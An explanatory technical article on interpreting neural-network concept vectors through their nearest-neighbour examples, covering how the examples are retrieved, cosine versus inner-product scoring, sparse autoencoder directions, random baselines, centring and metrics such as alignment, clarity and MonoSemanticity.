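# Nearest-neighbour examples as explanations of learned concepts, and how to score them

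## Concept vectors and the examples nearest to them

A concept vector is a direction inside a neural network that researchers take to represent one concept, such as stripes, grass or harsh criticism of a film. The vector is a list of numbers, usually hundreds or thousands, that nobody can interpret just by reading it, so researchers often explain it with examples. They search a collection of images or texts for the vector's nearest neighbours, which are the items that score highest against it, and show them to a person. If all the items show grass, the person concludes that the vector represents grass.

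The method takes little compute and is common in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. But it is easy to read too much into the examples. If the ten nearest examples are all pictures of grass, they also all show something green, and quite possibly an outdoor scene, and the vector may represent any of these.

### Activations and patches

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which converts one list of numbers into another. An activation is the list that a layer produces for an input or part of an input. An activation of 512 numbers can be seen as a point in a 512-dimensional space, or as an arrow from the origin to that point. A concept vector is an arrow in the same space, so we can calculate how closely its direction matches that of an activation.

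Many networks produce a separate activation for each part of the input. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) illustrate this with the image classifier VGG-16 in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*. The network takes a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, and its fifth block of layers outputs a 7 by 7 grid with 512 numbers at each position, so one picture yields 49 activations. Each activation depends on a square of 164 by 164 pixels, which is its patch. Neighbouring patches start only 16 pixels apart, and each covers more than half the area of the picture, so a patch that seems to be about grass can easily contain most of a rabbit.

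For text, a patch is a run of words. Large language models produce one activation per token (a word or a piece of a word), and that activation depends on all the text before the token. These activations can be long. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), for example, uses concept vectors of 5,376 numbers in Google's Gemma3-27B.

### Where the vectors come from

The oldest common method starts from labelled examples. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) collect pictures of a concept, such as stripes, and a set of random pictures. They train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations and take the vector perpendicular to its boundary. Some of their concepts needed only 30 pictures from a search engine. A simpler related method, common for language models, subtracts one average from another. For example, each Gemma vector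 is the activation for the prompt "Tell me about" followed by a word, minus the mean activation over 100 unrelated words.

Other methods need no labels. Clustering sorts the activations of many patches into groups and uses the mean of each group as a vector. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which the activations vary most. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra model that learns to write each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set.

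Yeh and colleagues adjust a set of vectors until the classifier's predictions can be recovered from the patches' similarities to those vectors, while also pulling each vector towards its nearest patches. Because the method partly builds in the closeness between a vector and its neighbours, that closeness is weaker evidence that the vector is a good one.

A cluster mean or an SAE direction has no name, so its nearest neighbours are often the first clue to its meaning. A vector trained on labelled examples takes its name from the label, but that name may be wrong. Kim and colleagues warn that even a randomly chosen set of images produces a vector, because the classifier will find some boundary. They therefore train the vector many times, typically 500, and keep the concept only if its measured effect on the model's output is consistent. They also look at examples. When they used a vector trained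 on pictures of the concept "CEO" to sort pictures of stripes that were not in the training set, the top three were pinstripes. When they used a vector for "model women" to sort pictures of neckties, the top three showed women in neckties. The vectors had picked up at least the clothes and the sex of the people in the training pictures.

### Definition by pointing

Ostensive definition is the philosophical term for explaining a word by pointing to instances of it. This is useful for neural networks because, as De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, a description can only convey concepts that the describer has words for, whereas an example only has to be an instance of the concept. An image network may well have a direction for a texture that English has no word for, and a few image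 patches would convey it.

The classic difficulty is that the same instances fit many meanings. In sections 28 to 30 of his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein discusses someone who defines "two" by pointing at two nuts. He calls the definition perfectly exact, yet the learner may take "two" to be the name of this particular group of nuts. An ostensive definition, he writes, "can be variously interpreted in every case". Background knowledge resolves the ambiguity in ordinary life. For example, a learner who already knows that a colour word is coming will understand "that is called 'sepia'" at once. But people who look at the neighbours of an unlabelled vector don't know beforehand whether the direction tracks a colour, an object, a texture or a position in the frame.

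W. V. O. Quine pushed the problem further with a story that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains. A translator hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs by, and she writes down "rabbit". When she tests the guess, the speaker assents to "gavagai" for a second rabbit and dissents for an owl. These responses fit "undetached rabbit part" equally well, and more rabbits won't help, because wherever there is a rabbit there are also rabbit parts. In a passage from *Word and Object* (1960), which the teaching handout *Quine's Argument Against the Idea of Linguistic Rules and/or Knowledge* reproduces, Quine says that a linguist who settles on whole rabbits assumes the speaker is enough like us to have a short term for rabbits and none for rabbit parts. Anyone who names a concept vector makes the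 same assumption about a network, which has much less in common with us than Quine's speaker does.

The everyday version of Quine's problem is milder and more useful to think about. *Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) explains why a network treats a striped shirt and a striped blouse as similar. The most important of its 1,500 concepts for this pair is c1184. The four patches that most activate c1184 show stripes, and a heatmap of where the concept occurs in the shirt also falls on the stripes, so the paper names it the "stripe concept" for its dataset. That name is a reasonable guess, but four patches of striped clothing are also compatible with "shirt fabric" or with "sharp parallel edges" of any kind.

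Unlike Quine's rival translations, these interpretations can be told apart by computing the scores of a plain shirt, a zebra and a picket fence and seeing which are high. But a list of nearest neighbours contains no such test cases. It includes only high-scoring examples, so it has no equivalent of Quine's translator asking about an owl and being told "no".

### Retrieving the neighbours

The procedure of Yeh and colleagues is a good historical model, and it is still recognisable in work from 2026.

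The search starts with a probing corpus, the collection of inputs to search. The picture corpus was the training images of a dataset with 50 animal classes, 26,905 images in all. The text corpus was 37,500 film reviews, which were also used to train a small network to tell positive reviews from negative ones. The search can only return inputs that are in the corpus. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures with their "CEO" vector, every candidate was a picture of stripes, so the result shows which stripes lie nearest to the vector but not whether a picture of an office or a grey-haired man would lie nearer.

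The researchers then cut the images into overlapping windows like those of VGG-16, and the reviews into runs of ten consecutive words. They run the network and record the activation of each patch at one chosen layer. Yeh and colleagues choose the layer by starting near the output and moving back until they reach one the user is happy with. They note that layers near the output encode more abstract concepts over larger patches, while earlier layers encode more specific concepts over smaller ones. The same search can therefore find quite different concepts at two layers, and the choice of layer depends on the user's taste.

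They then scale every activation to length one and take its inner product with the concept vector, multiplying the matching entries of the two vectors and adding up the results. They rank the patches by that number and show the top K. K varies with the purpose, and was ten neighbours per concept in a study with human participants but 500 in a count of typical words. If several top patches come from the same picture, they show only the highest-ranked one.

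In the animal pictures, the patches nearest to one vector showed grass texture, and that vector mattered for the classes squirrel, rabbit and bobcat. In the film reviews, the runs of words nearest to the first of four concepts included "wasting my time with a comment but this movie". Yeh and colleagues read this concept as direct criticism of the film. Word counts support their reading, since "worst" appears 168 times in the 500 nearest runs, "awful" 42 times and "waste" 34 times.

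The third concept is much harder to interpret. Its nearest runs include "better than most sequels for tv movies i hate" and "male because marie has a crush on her attractive". Yeh and colleagues suggest that it covers talk about the plot without direct praise or blame, within a mostly positive group. They may be right, but the most frequent word in its 500 nearest runs, "movies", occurs only 19 times, and it would be easy to come up with two or three other readings. Part of the problem is missing context, because a ten-word run begins and ends in mid-sentence. The rest of the review might explain the mention of Marie's crush.

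Searches on language models now usually show more. De Schamphelaere and colleagues describe a search over ten million tokens of text, cut into 64-token windows that start every 32 tokens. They score every token in a window against the vector and give the window the score of its highest-scoring token. Readers see all 64 tokens, so unless the display marks that token, they have to guess which part of the passage produced the score.

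Their results also show that the nearest example can be some way from the target, even in a corpus of ten million tokens. They used activations from held-out text as target vectors and searched the corpus for the closest match. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the best window scored about 0.60 on average, and each doubling of the corpus added about 0.025. A language model they trained to write matching text scored 0.80 with a single attempt.

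*CoProNN* (Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann, 2024) also uses nearest neighbours, but it starts from a concept whose meaning is already fixed. Experts describe the concept in words, an image generator produces pictures of it, and the method finds which of those pictures lie nearest to a new photograph. It uses these neighbours to determine whether the concept applies to the photograph.

### Inner product and cosine

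Scaling the activations to length one sounds like housekeeping, but it can change which examples a person gets to see.

The inner product of a vector v and an activation x depends on the angle between them and on how long they are. The cosine depends on the angle alone, because it divides the lengths out:

cos(v, x) = (v · x) / (|v| |x|)

Take the concept vector v = (1, 0) and three patches with activations of two numbers each.

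| Activation | Length | Inner product with v | Cosine with v |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 5 | 3 | 0.6 |
| (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| (0.1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |

The activation (3, 4) ranks first by inner product but last by cosine. The activation (2, 0) points exactly along the concept vector, while (3, 4) has a larger component perpendicular to that vector than along it, and has the larger inner product because it is longer. Scaling the activations to unit length changes the ranking, but scaling the concept vector doesn't, because that multiplies every score by the same number. Yeh and colleagues scale both to unit length, so their inner product is a cosine.

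There is evidence that activation length causes trouble in language models. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) trained one SAE that scores activations by inner product and another that scores them by cosine, then examined the units in each that had no close counterpart in the other. In the inner-product SAE, these unmatched units responded 22 times as often to the longest quarter of token activations as to the shortest quarter, compared with 4.7 times in the cosine SAE. The paper concludes that the unmatched inner-product units encode magnitude and not content. Someone looking for a theme in the top examples of such a unit would be looking at tokens whose shared property is that their activations are long.

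Cosine also has a weakness, because it ignores length. In the last row of the table, the activation (0.1, 0) gets a perfect score even though its length is only 0.1. If length reflects how strongly a concept is present, cosine can rank a faint instance above a clear one. *Size Doesn't Matter* argues that what a language model computes depends mostly on direction, which favours cosine for those models. For image networks the question is open, but producing both lists and comparing them takes little work.

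In many networks, activations share a large component, so they all point in roughly the same direction (anisotropy) and unrelated inputs come out as similar. To reduce this component's influence on the score, De Schamphelaere and colleagues also subtract the corpus's average activation from the target vector and from every token's activation before computing the cosine.

Some vectors also have an arbitrary sign. A principal component, for example, defines a line but not a direction along it, so v and −v are equally valid, yet their nearest neighbours are unrelated. When Yeh and colleagues automatically checked whether their vectors and those of rival methods matched known shapes, they tried both signs of every vector and kept whichever matched better.

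### The examples of a sparse autoencoder's latent

SAEs need separate treatment, because each unit of an SAE comes with two directions. These units are the latents. An SAE first computes a value for each latent from the activation x, and then rebuilds the activation from those values:

h = ReLU(W_enc x + b)

x̂ = W_dec h

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The encoder matrix W_enc holds one direction per latent, which determines when the latent responds. The decoder matrix W_dec holds another direction per latent, which the SAE adds to its reconstruction x̂ in proportion to the latent's value. Training penalises both the difference between x and x̂ and the total size of the latent values, so most of them are zero for any given input. A latent's "concept vector" usually means its decoder direction. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026), for instance, treats each column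 of the decoder as a learned feature direction and the latent's value as the strength of that feature on a given token.

In *Prototype-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Whole Slide Image Classification*, Sun, van Midden and colleagues (2025) applied this to microscope slides of tissue. Their SAE has 2,048 latents, of which about ten are non-zero for a typical patch, and only 74 ever responded across 7.7 million training patches. They drew 10,000 tumour patches and 10,000 normal ones as a probing corpus, picked the ten patches with the highest value for each latent, and asked pathologists to name what they saw. Several latents responded to flaws in the slides, such as regions out of focus. A pathologist judged 75 per cent of the concepts in one dataset and 86 per cent in the other to be monosemantic, meaning that each captured a single feature. This judgement rests on the strongest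 ten patches out of 20,000, though, so it gives little evidence of what else those latents respond to more weakly.

Sun and colleagues ranked patches by the latent's value, and that is the usual practice. These top-activating examples need not be the patches closest to the latent's decoder direction, for two reasons. De Schamphelaere and colleagues write out the value of a latent with encoder direction w and bias b:

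ReLU(cos(w, x) |w| |x| + b)

For any one latent, |w| and b are the same on every input, so the ranking depends on the cosine multiplied by the length of the activation. This is the same as ranking by inner product, so it also favours long activations. The cosine is with the latent's encoder direction, which can differ from its decoder direction. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) measured how closely the two directions agree in publicly released SAEs. For the language model Gemma-2-9B, the average cosine between them was about 0.8, falling to about 0.55 in the early layers. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was well below the Gemma values throughout.

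Encoder and decoder directions with a cosine similarity of 0.8 are 37 degrees apart, which is enough that they can rank two examples in opposite orders. Suppose the encoder direction is (1, 0) and the decoder direction is (0.8, 0.6). An activation of (1, 0) scores 1 against the encoder and 0.8 against the decoder. An activation of (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.6 against the encoder and 0.96 against the decoder. Both activations have length one, so the rankings would still be reversed under cosine scoring.

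Some SAEs keep only the K highest latent values for each input and set the rest to zero. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes how such an SAE may learn a decoder direction correctly while the corresponding encoder entry is almost never among the top K, because another latent usually has a higher value. A search for the decoder direction's nearest neighbours could then return a good set of examples for a latent that is rarely active. Ranking examples by closeness to the decoder direction and ranking them by the latent's activation are both legitimate, but they describe different things, and a set of examples is hard to interpret without knowing which ranking produced it.

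### What to ask of a set of examples

Every vector has ten nearest neighbours, even one that represents no concept, so it makes sense to check whether the neighbours are close to it. The obvious measure is their average similarity to the vector. Yeh and colleagues displayed only concepts for which this average was above 0.8.

Examples that score well against a concept vector are not always alike. One patch may score well because of the grass in it and another because of the fur, and a person who looks at the pair will struggle to name a concept they share. Patches can also be alike for a trivial reason, such as being overlapping crops of the same photograph.

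The examples may not be representative, because they are chosen as the most extreme cases in the corpus. A latent whose ten strongest patches all show one kind of gland may also respond at half strength to thousands of patches that show something else, and the display would look the same whether or not it did.

Finally, the nearest examples show which inputs align with a direction, but not whether the direction affects the model's output. A direction can align with grass even if removing it wouldn't change the output. Kim and colleagues built a separate test for this, which measures whether moving an activation slightly along the concept vector raises the score of a class such as "zebra". *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) scores latents in language models on how well they capture patterns in the input and, separately, on whether they have an understandable effect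 on the output. Latents rarely score high on both, so one with clear examples can still be of little use for steering (changing what a model writes by altering its activations). Discarding the latents with low output scores made steering work two to three times better.

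## Scoring how close the examples lie to the vector

The alignment score is the average cosine between a concept vector c and its K nearest neighbours, x₁ to x_K:

R = (cos(c, x₁) + … + cos(c, x_K)) / K

A score of 1 means every neighbour points exactly along the vector, and a score of 0 means the neighbours are on average at right angles to it.

Yeh and colleagues proposed the score to measure how good a nearest-neighbour explanation is. They compute it for one class at a time and search only that class's pictures, so a grass vector might score well for rabbits and badly for whales. With K fixed, restricting the search can lower the score but not raise it, because every patch in the smaller search is also in the larger one. A vector therefore scores at least as well on the whole corpus as on any one class. A low score for one class may only mean that the class rarely shows the concept.

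They describe the score as an average, but their printed formula adds up the inner products over all neighbours and all concepts without dividing. They must mean the average, because their cut-off of 0.8 would be pointless for a sum. They set K, the number of neighbours, to half the average class size, which is about 269 for the animal pictures, so a sum would pass 0.8 once the inner products averaged 0.003.

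An average can also hide a few poor matches. Eight neighbours with a similarity of 0.97 and two with 0.12 average 0.8, but the last two will puzzle a person who sees all ten patches. Reporting the lowest similarity alongside the average exposes these poor matches.

### A score that training raises

Yeh and colleagues don't only use the alignment score to judge finished vectors. They also train the vectors to raise it, through the regulariser, the part of the training objective that is meant to make the concepts interpretable:

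λ₁ · Σₖ Σ_{x ∈ Tₖ} (x · cₖ) / (mK) − λ₂ · Σ_{j≠k} (cⱼ · cₖ) / (m(m − 1))

Here m is the number of concept vectors, Tₖ is the set of K nearest neighbours of vector cₖ, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights the researchers choose. The first term is the alignment score averaged over all concepts. The second term is the average similarity between different concept vectors. Subtracting it discourages several vectors from converging on the same cluster of patches.

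The second term is a weak safeguard against duplicate concepts, because it acts on an average over all pairs. In the animal experiment m was 70, so there were 2,415 pairs, and one pair of nearly identical vectors raises the average by only about 0.0004. Duplicates did appear, and after Yeh and colleagues removed one vector from any pair whose inner product was above 0.95, only 53 of the 70 were left.

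The alignment score is a circular test of these vectors because the first term moved them towards their neighbours during training. A high score therefore shows mainly that the training worked. The effect was probably strongest in the animal experiment, where both weights were 10, compared with 0.1 for the film reviews. Yeh and colleagues raised the weights because optimisation is harder in a deeper network and they wanted to keep the concepts interpretable. They used the 0.8 cut-off for these animal concepts.

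A score above 0.8 means that the patches on display are close to the vector. It doesn't establish that the vector represents something the network distinguishes, because a vector can reach a high score by moving into any dense clump of patches. Ranking methods by alignment is also unfair. As Yeh and colleagues note, k-means clustering also encourages closeness to the nearest neighbours, whereas principal component analysis doesn't, so k-means would start with an advantage.

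Scoring the vectors on the 2,965 pictures that Yeh and colleagues held back for evaluation would remove the high score of a vector that fits only an accidental clump in the training pictures. But a vector that fits blurred backgrounds would still score high, because the new pictures have blurred backgrounds too.

### What a high score guarantees

The alignment score sets a lower limit on how similar the neighbours are to each other, because neighbours that are all close to one vector can't be arbitrarily far apart.

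Suppose the K neighbours all have length one and their average alignment R is at least 0. Call their sum s. The inner product of s with the concept vector is KR, and because the concept vector has length one, s must be at least KR long. The squared length of s is also equal to K + K(K − 1)P, where P is the mean cosine between different neighbours: the K comes from each neighbour's product with itself, and the rest from the K(K − 1) products between different ones. So K + K(K − 1)P is at least K²R², which rearranges to

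P ≥ (KR² − 1) / (K − 1)

For ten neighbours with an average alignment of 0.8, this gives (6.4 − 1)/9 = 0.6. With many neighbours the limit approaches R², or 0.64.

A set with a mean pairwise cosine of 0.6 can still consist of two quite different groups. For example, two groups of five identical patches could lie on opposite sides of the concept vector, each patch at a cosine of 0.8 to it (an angle of about 37 degrees). Patches from different groups would then be about 74 degrees apart. The 20 pairs within groups would have a cosine of 1 and the 25 pairs across groups a cosine of only 0.28, so the mean would be exactly 0.6, the lowest the inequality allows. If one group showed grass and the other fur, the vector would lie midway between them and still have a cosine of 0.8 to every patch.

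| Alignment score R | Lowest possible mean similarity among ten neighbours | Similarity between two equal groups on opposite sides of the vector |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.17 | −0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.43 | −0.02 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| 0.9 | 0.79 | 0.62 |

The table gives some support to a cut-off around 0.8. Two equal groups of patches at right angles to each other can score at most 0.71, so the cut-off excludes them. It doesn't exclude all uneven mixtures, because eight identical patches and two at right angles to them can reach 0.82. A score as low as 0.32 doesn't guarantee any similarity among the patches, since ten patches that are all at right angles to one another can have that average alignment with a vector that runs between them.

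The inequality doesn't work in reverse. Ten identical patches at 60 degrees to the concept vector have a mutual similarity of 1, but their alignment score is only 0.5. If the vector represents zebras and the corpus contains none, the search could easily return ten very similar horses. A score based only on similarity between examples would rate them highly, while the alignment score would show that something was wrong.

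### What a random vector would score

Whether 0.8 is high depends on what a meaningless vector would score. The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is about 0.044 for 512 dimensions. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) uses this as its baseline for comparing vectors.

A nearest-neighbour search doesn't draw one patch at random, though. It takes the best of a great many. For N patches spread evenly over all directions, the best cosine with a random vector is roughly

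√(2 ln N / d)

For a million patches in 512 dimensions, the formula gives 0.23, which is slightly too high. The typical best match is nearer 0.21, and the ten best average about 0.20. A corpus ten times larger would raise the formula's value only to 0.25. The number of dimensions matters more. In the 5,376 dimensions of the Gemma vectors described earlier, a million evenly spread patches would give 0.07.

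The chance level depends heavily on how activations are spread over directions. The figure of 0.2 assumes an even spread, which real activations don't have. If the patches and the vector varied along only 50 of the 512 dimensions, the best of a million patches would reach about 0.6 by chance, which is much closer to a score of 0.8.

Activations that come out of a ReLU have no negative entries, so no two of them can have a negative cosine. Even unrelated activations can have a cosine well above zero. For example, if two long lists of numbers are drawn independently from a bell curve centred on zero and their negative numbers are replaced with zeros, their cosine will be close to 1/π, or 0.32. A ReLU follows each convolution in Inception-V3, the classifier that Yeh and colleagues used for the animals, so their cut-off was probably easier to meet than it looks.

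### Activations that share a direction

Anisotropy varies a lot between networks. In *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, Filus and Pokuciński (2026) measured it in three image models as the mean cosine between the activations of different pictures from Mini-ImageNet, a collection of everyday pictures in 100 classes. The mean cosine was 0.52 for CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions, 0.33 for BLIP2, which also combines pictures and language, and 0.07 for DINOv3, which learned from pictures alone.

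The mean cosine between pictures determines how well a completely uninformative vector can score. If we scale every activation to length one and average them, the length of that average is the square root of the mean cosine between pictures (for a large collection). This length is also the average cosine between a picture and a vector that points along the average. For CLIP it is √0.52, or about 0.72, so a "concept" that is just the average picture has a mean cosine of 0.72 with the pictures in the corpus. Its ten nearest neighbours would score higher, and could well exceed 0.8. The same calculation gives 0.57 for BLIP2 and 0.26 for DINOv3.

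The two groups in the earlier example also look worse in this light. They had a cosine of 0.28 with each other, which is less than the 0.33 between two arbitrary pictures in BLIP2 and far less than the 0.52 in CLIP. In either model, a set of examples could pass the 0.8 cut-off even though its two halves were less alike than two pictures drawn at random. (Filus and Pokuciński measured whole pictures, and the values for patches may differ.)

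Concept vectors can also lie close together. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) found that different concept vectors in one version of CLIP had a mean cosine of 0.69, with a standard deviation of 0.07. A cosine of 0.8 between two concepts in that space is only about one and a half standard deviations above the mean.

Anisotropy makes random directions too easy to beat as a baseline. In a space like CLIP's, much of each activation's length lies along the shared direction, and a random vector is almost at right angles to that direction. If the rest of the variation were spread evenly over 512 dimensions, the best of a million patches would score only about 0.15 with a typical random vector, compared with 0.21 if the activations themselves were spread evenly. The average picture scores 0.72 or more, so a vector can beat every random direction by a wide margin just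 by containing some of the average.

### Centring and baselines

The usual remedy is centring, which means subtracting the average activation from each activation, as De Schamphelaere and colleagues did in their search. For example, the activations (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a cosine of 0.8. Subtracting their average, (3, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine of −1. The raw cosine almost entirely hides the fact that the two activations lie in opposite directions from their average.

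In real networks the effect is smaller but still large. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, clustered activations from the small language model Pythia-160m and the image model DINOv2. The mean cosine between cluster means was 0.362 for Pythia and 0.298 for DINOv2. After centring, both were within 0.002 of zero. Brzozowski and Chung compare the uncentred case to a distant galaxy, whose stars all lie in nearly the same direction from Earth, however far apart they are.

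Centring requires choosing which average to subtract. The DINOv2 activations all came from pictures of rabbits, so their average contains whatever most of those pictures share, which may well include grass. Subtracting it would then remove some of the grass signal along with the uninformative part. For a score limited to one class, like that of Yeh and colleagues, it is safer to subtract the average of the whole corpus, unless the aim is to find what varies within the class.

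Whether to subtract the average from the concept vector as well depends on how the vector was made. A cluster mean is a position in activation space, so it contains the shared part and needs the same subtraction as the activations. The difference between two average activations is a displacement and doesn't need it because, as *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* points out, any constant offset has already cancelled. SAE decoder directions are usually also displacements. Most SAEs add them to a fixed starting point near the centre of the data, so it is natural to compare the decoder direction with the activation minus that starting point.

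Models that handle both pictures and text need two averages. *Interpreting the linear structure of vision-language model embedding spaces* (2025) found that in CLIP and three similar models, two pictures or two texts are more alike than a picture and a text. If the concept vector comes from a word and the examples are pictures, the raw scores will be low even for a perfect match, so a cut-off of 0.8 would be too high. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) corrects for this by subtracting the average picture from each picture and the average concept vector from each concept vector, then scaling the results to length one. It computes the average concept vector over the 13,000 most frequent words in a set of captions.

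A centred score still needs a baseline, because centring removes the shared direction but leaves activations varying more in some directions than in others. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) tests for meaningful concepts by checking whether activations favour some directions over others, and warns that differences in scale between directions can be mistaken for structure. A suitable random baseline would therefore use vectors drawn with the same spread as the centred activations. A stricter one would use the activations of randomly chosen patches as if they were concept vectors, and would not count a patch itself or others from the same picture as its neighbours. For example, a concept with neighbours at 0.8 is unremarkable if arbitrary patches have neighbours at 0.75.

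For any uncentred score, the comparisons should also include the average activation. All of these vectors should go through the same search, with the same K and corpus, since both affect the result. An alignment of 0.8 can't be interpreted without these comparisons.

### How far learned directions lie from any real activation

*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) uses a close relative of the alignment score, called the out-of-distribution (OOD) score, to measure whether the directions an SAE learns resemble anything in the data. For each direction in a dictionary (the full set of directions that a method learns), it takes the highest cosine similarity with any real activation. It then averages these values over the dictionary and subtracts the result from 1. The OOD score is therefore one minus the alignment score for K = 1, and low values mean that the directions lie close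 to real activations.

They trained several methods on DINOv2 with 2,000 concepts each. A standard SAE that keeps only the K highest latent values had an OOD score of 0.551, so the average cosine between a direction and its closest activation was 0.449, an angle of about 63 degrees. An SAE that instead penalises the total size of the latent values did slightly better, with an average cosine of 0.549, but both averages are well below 0.8.

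Fel and colleagues argue that this distance is a defect because a direction unrelated to the data may not engage any real mechanism in the network. Their archetypal SAE builds each direction as a weighted average of real activations. In practice, they use 32,000 cluster means in place of the individual activations. A relaxed version, which also allows a small correction, reached an average best cosine of 0.94 and reconstructed the activations about as well as the standard SAE.

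That 0.94 is circular in the same way as the scores of Yeh and colleagues, because the method keeps its directions near the data by design. Anisotropy may have raised it further, since an average of many activations tends to point along the direction they share and so has a fairly high cosine with nearly any activation. Fel and colleagues write that they standardised the data, which would remove the shared part, but Brzozowski and Chung checked the public code and found no centring or standardisation. Their criticism concerns a different measure, the agreement between two training runs, but uncentred activations would inflate the OOD score's cosines in the same way.

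There is also good reason to doubt that an SAE direction should be close to any activation, since the SAE rebuilds each activation from several directions. If five directions at right angles contribute equally, the activation has a cosine of 1/√5, or 0.447, with each of them. This is almost exactly the average that Fel and colleagues found for the standard SAE. For one direction to have a cosine of 0.8 with the activation, it would have to supply 64 per cent of the activation's squared length. The cut-off of Yeh and colleagues would therefore reject many SAE latents just because other things were present in the same patch.

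In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) report results that fit this explanation. They trained three types of SAE on patches from three image models and three collections of pictures, making 27 combinations. The average best cosine ranged from 0.13 to 0.23 for the type in which about half of all latents were active on a typical patch, and from 0.24 to 0.41 for the two sparser types. The more directions an SAE combines, the less any single one resembles the total. But the sparsest type, with under one per cent of its latents active, did not consistently have higher cosines than the type with about 20 per cent, so the number of active latents can't be the whole explanation.

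Chiaburu and colleagues also tested whether SAEs with directions close to the data have latents that are easier to describe. A language model reads captions of patches from a latent's top pictures, writes a description, and uses it to predict how strongly the latent responds to patches from other pictures. The description score is the correlation between the predicted and actual responses. The combination with the closest directions, at an average best cosine of 0.41, also had the highest description score, 0.43. But the combination with the most distant directions, at 0.13, still scored 0.35, while one in between, at 0.28, scored only 0.02. Over all 27 combinations, the correlation between the two measures was below 0.6, the level they count as high. The description scores are imperfect because the captions lose visual detail, which alone could give a latent for a subtle texture a low score.

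## Scoring how alike the examples are to one another

A coherence score measures how similar the examples are to one another, without comparing them to the concept vector. This makes it a fairer test of SAE latents, because if the patches that most activate a latent all show parrots, they look alike even if the latent's direction is only a small part of each activation. However, a coherent set can still be the wrong set, as when a search for zebras returns ten similar horses.

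### Clarity and polysemanticity

The simplest coherence score is the average cosine over all pairs of examples. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, call it clarity. They take the images that most activate a neuron, crop each one to the part responsible for the response, and pass the crops through a second network such as CLIP, which turns each crop into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the whole crop. Clarity is the average cosine between the embeddings of different crops.

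This score is calculated in the same way as the mean pairwise cosine P in the previous section, but with activations from the second network. P used activations from the network under study, so a high alignment score guarantees a fairly high P. The second network was not used to select the patches, so its similarities are better evidence that the patches are alike.

Dreyer and colleagues note that clarity is low when the examples contain a lot of distracting background, or when the concept is so abstract that the examples look unrelated at first glance. A neuron that responds to anything broken, whether a cup, a window or a fence, represents one concept but would probably have low clarity. They present clarity as a measure of how easy the common theme is to grasp, and it is safer to interpret it only that way.

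An average over pairs also hides whether the examples fall into groups. Dreyer and colleagues therefore add a polysemanticity score. They sort the examples into two clusters, add up the embeddings in each, and subtract the cosine between the two sums from 1. In the earlier case of five patches of grass and five of fur, identical within each group and with a cosine of 0.28 across groups, clarity is 0.6 and polysemanticity is 0.72. Ten patches that all have a cosine of 0.6 with each other also have a clarity of 0.6, but splitting them into any two groups of five gives a polysemanticity of only 0.12.

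Polysemanticity has a weakness: it counts a cluster of one as much as a cluster of nine. If nine crops are identical and the tenth is at right angles to them, clustering will put the tenth in its own cluster and polysemanticity will be 1, the same as for an even split between two unrelated concepts. Clarity would be 0.8 in the first case and 0.44 in the second, so the two scores are best read together.

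### Weighting each pair by activation

Clarity depends on how many examples are used to compute it. Ten may be too many for a latent that responds to one rare bird and too few for one that responds to grass. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), Pach, Karthik and colleagues propose the MonoSemanticity score, which avoids the need to choose a number by using every image and giving more weight to those that activate the latent strongly.

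They first embed a large set of images with a separate encoder, usually DINOv2, and compute the cosine s between every two embeddings. They then record the latent's activation a on each image and rescale it to run from 0 to 1:

ã = (a − lowest a) / (highest a − lowest a)

The weight of a pair of images is the product of their rescaled activations, so it is large only if both images activate the latent strongly. The score is the weighted average of the cosines over all pairs of different images n and m:

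MS = Σ ãₙ ãₘ sₙₘ / Σ ãₙ ãₘ

Suppose there are four images, with rescaled activations of 1, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.

| Pair | Cosine | Weight | Cosine × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.016 |
| Any pair with image 4 | any | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 0.98 | 0.756 |

The score is 0.756/0.98, or about 0.77. A plain average over the first three images would be 0.43, because it counts the weak third image as much as the other two.

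The formula in the preprint divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight, which changes the score in this example to about 0.13. The version Pach and colleagues published at NeurIPS divides by the total weight. The preprint's results must also have come from the weighted average, because it reports scores of 1.00 for sparse latents, which its printed formula can't produce. If a latent is fully active on one image in a hundred, only about one pair in ten thousand has any weight, so dividing by all pairs would cap the score at about 0.0001. The tables of best scores are also the same in both versions.

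Comparing every pair is slow for a large collection. Nasiri-Sarvi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *MonoLoss*, found a way to get the same number in one pass over the images. It needs three running totals: u, the sum of the rescaled activations; v, the sum of their squares; and w, the sum of the unit-length embeddings, each multiplied by its rescaled activation. Then

MS = (|w|² − v) / (u² − v)

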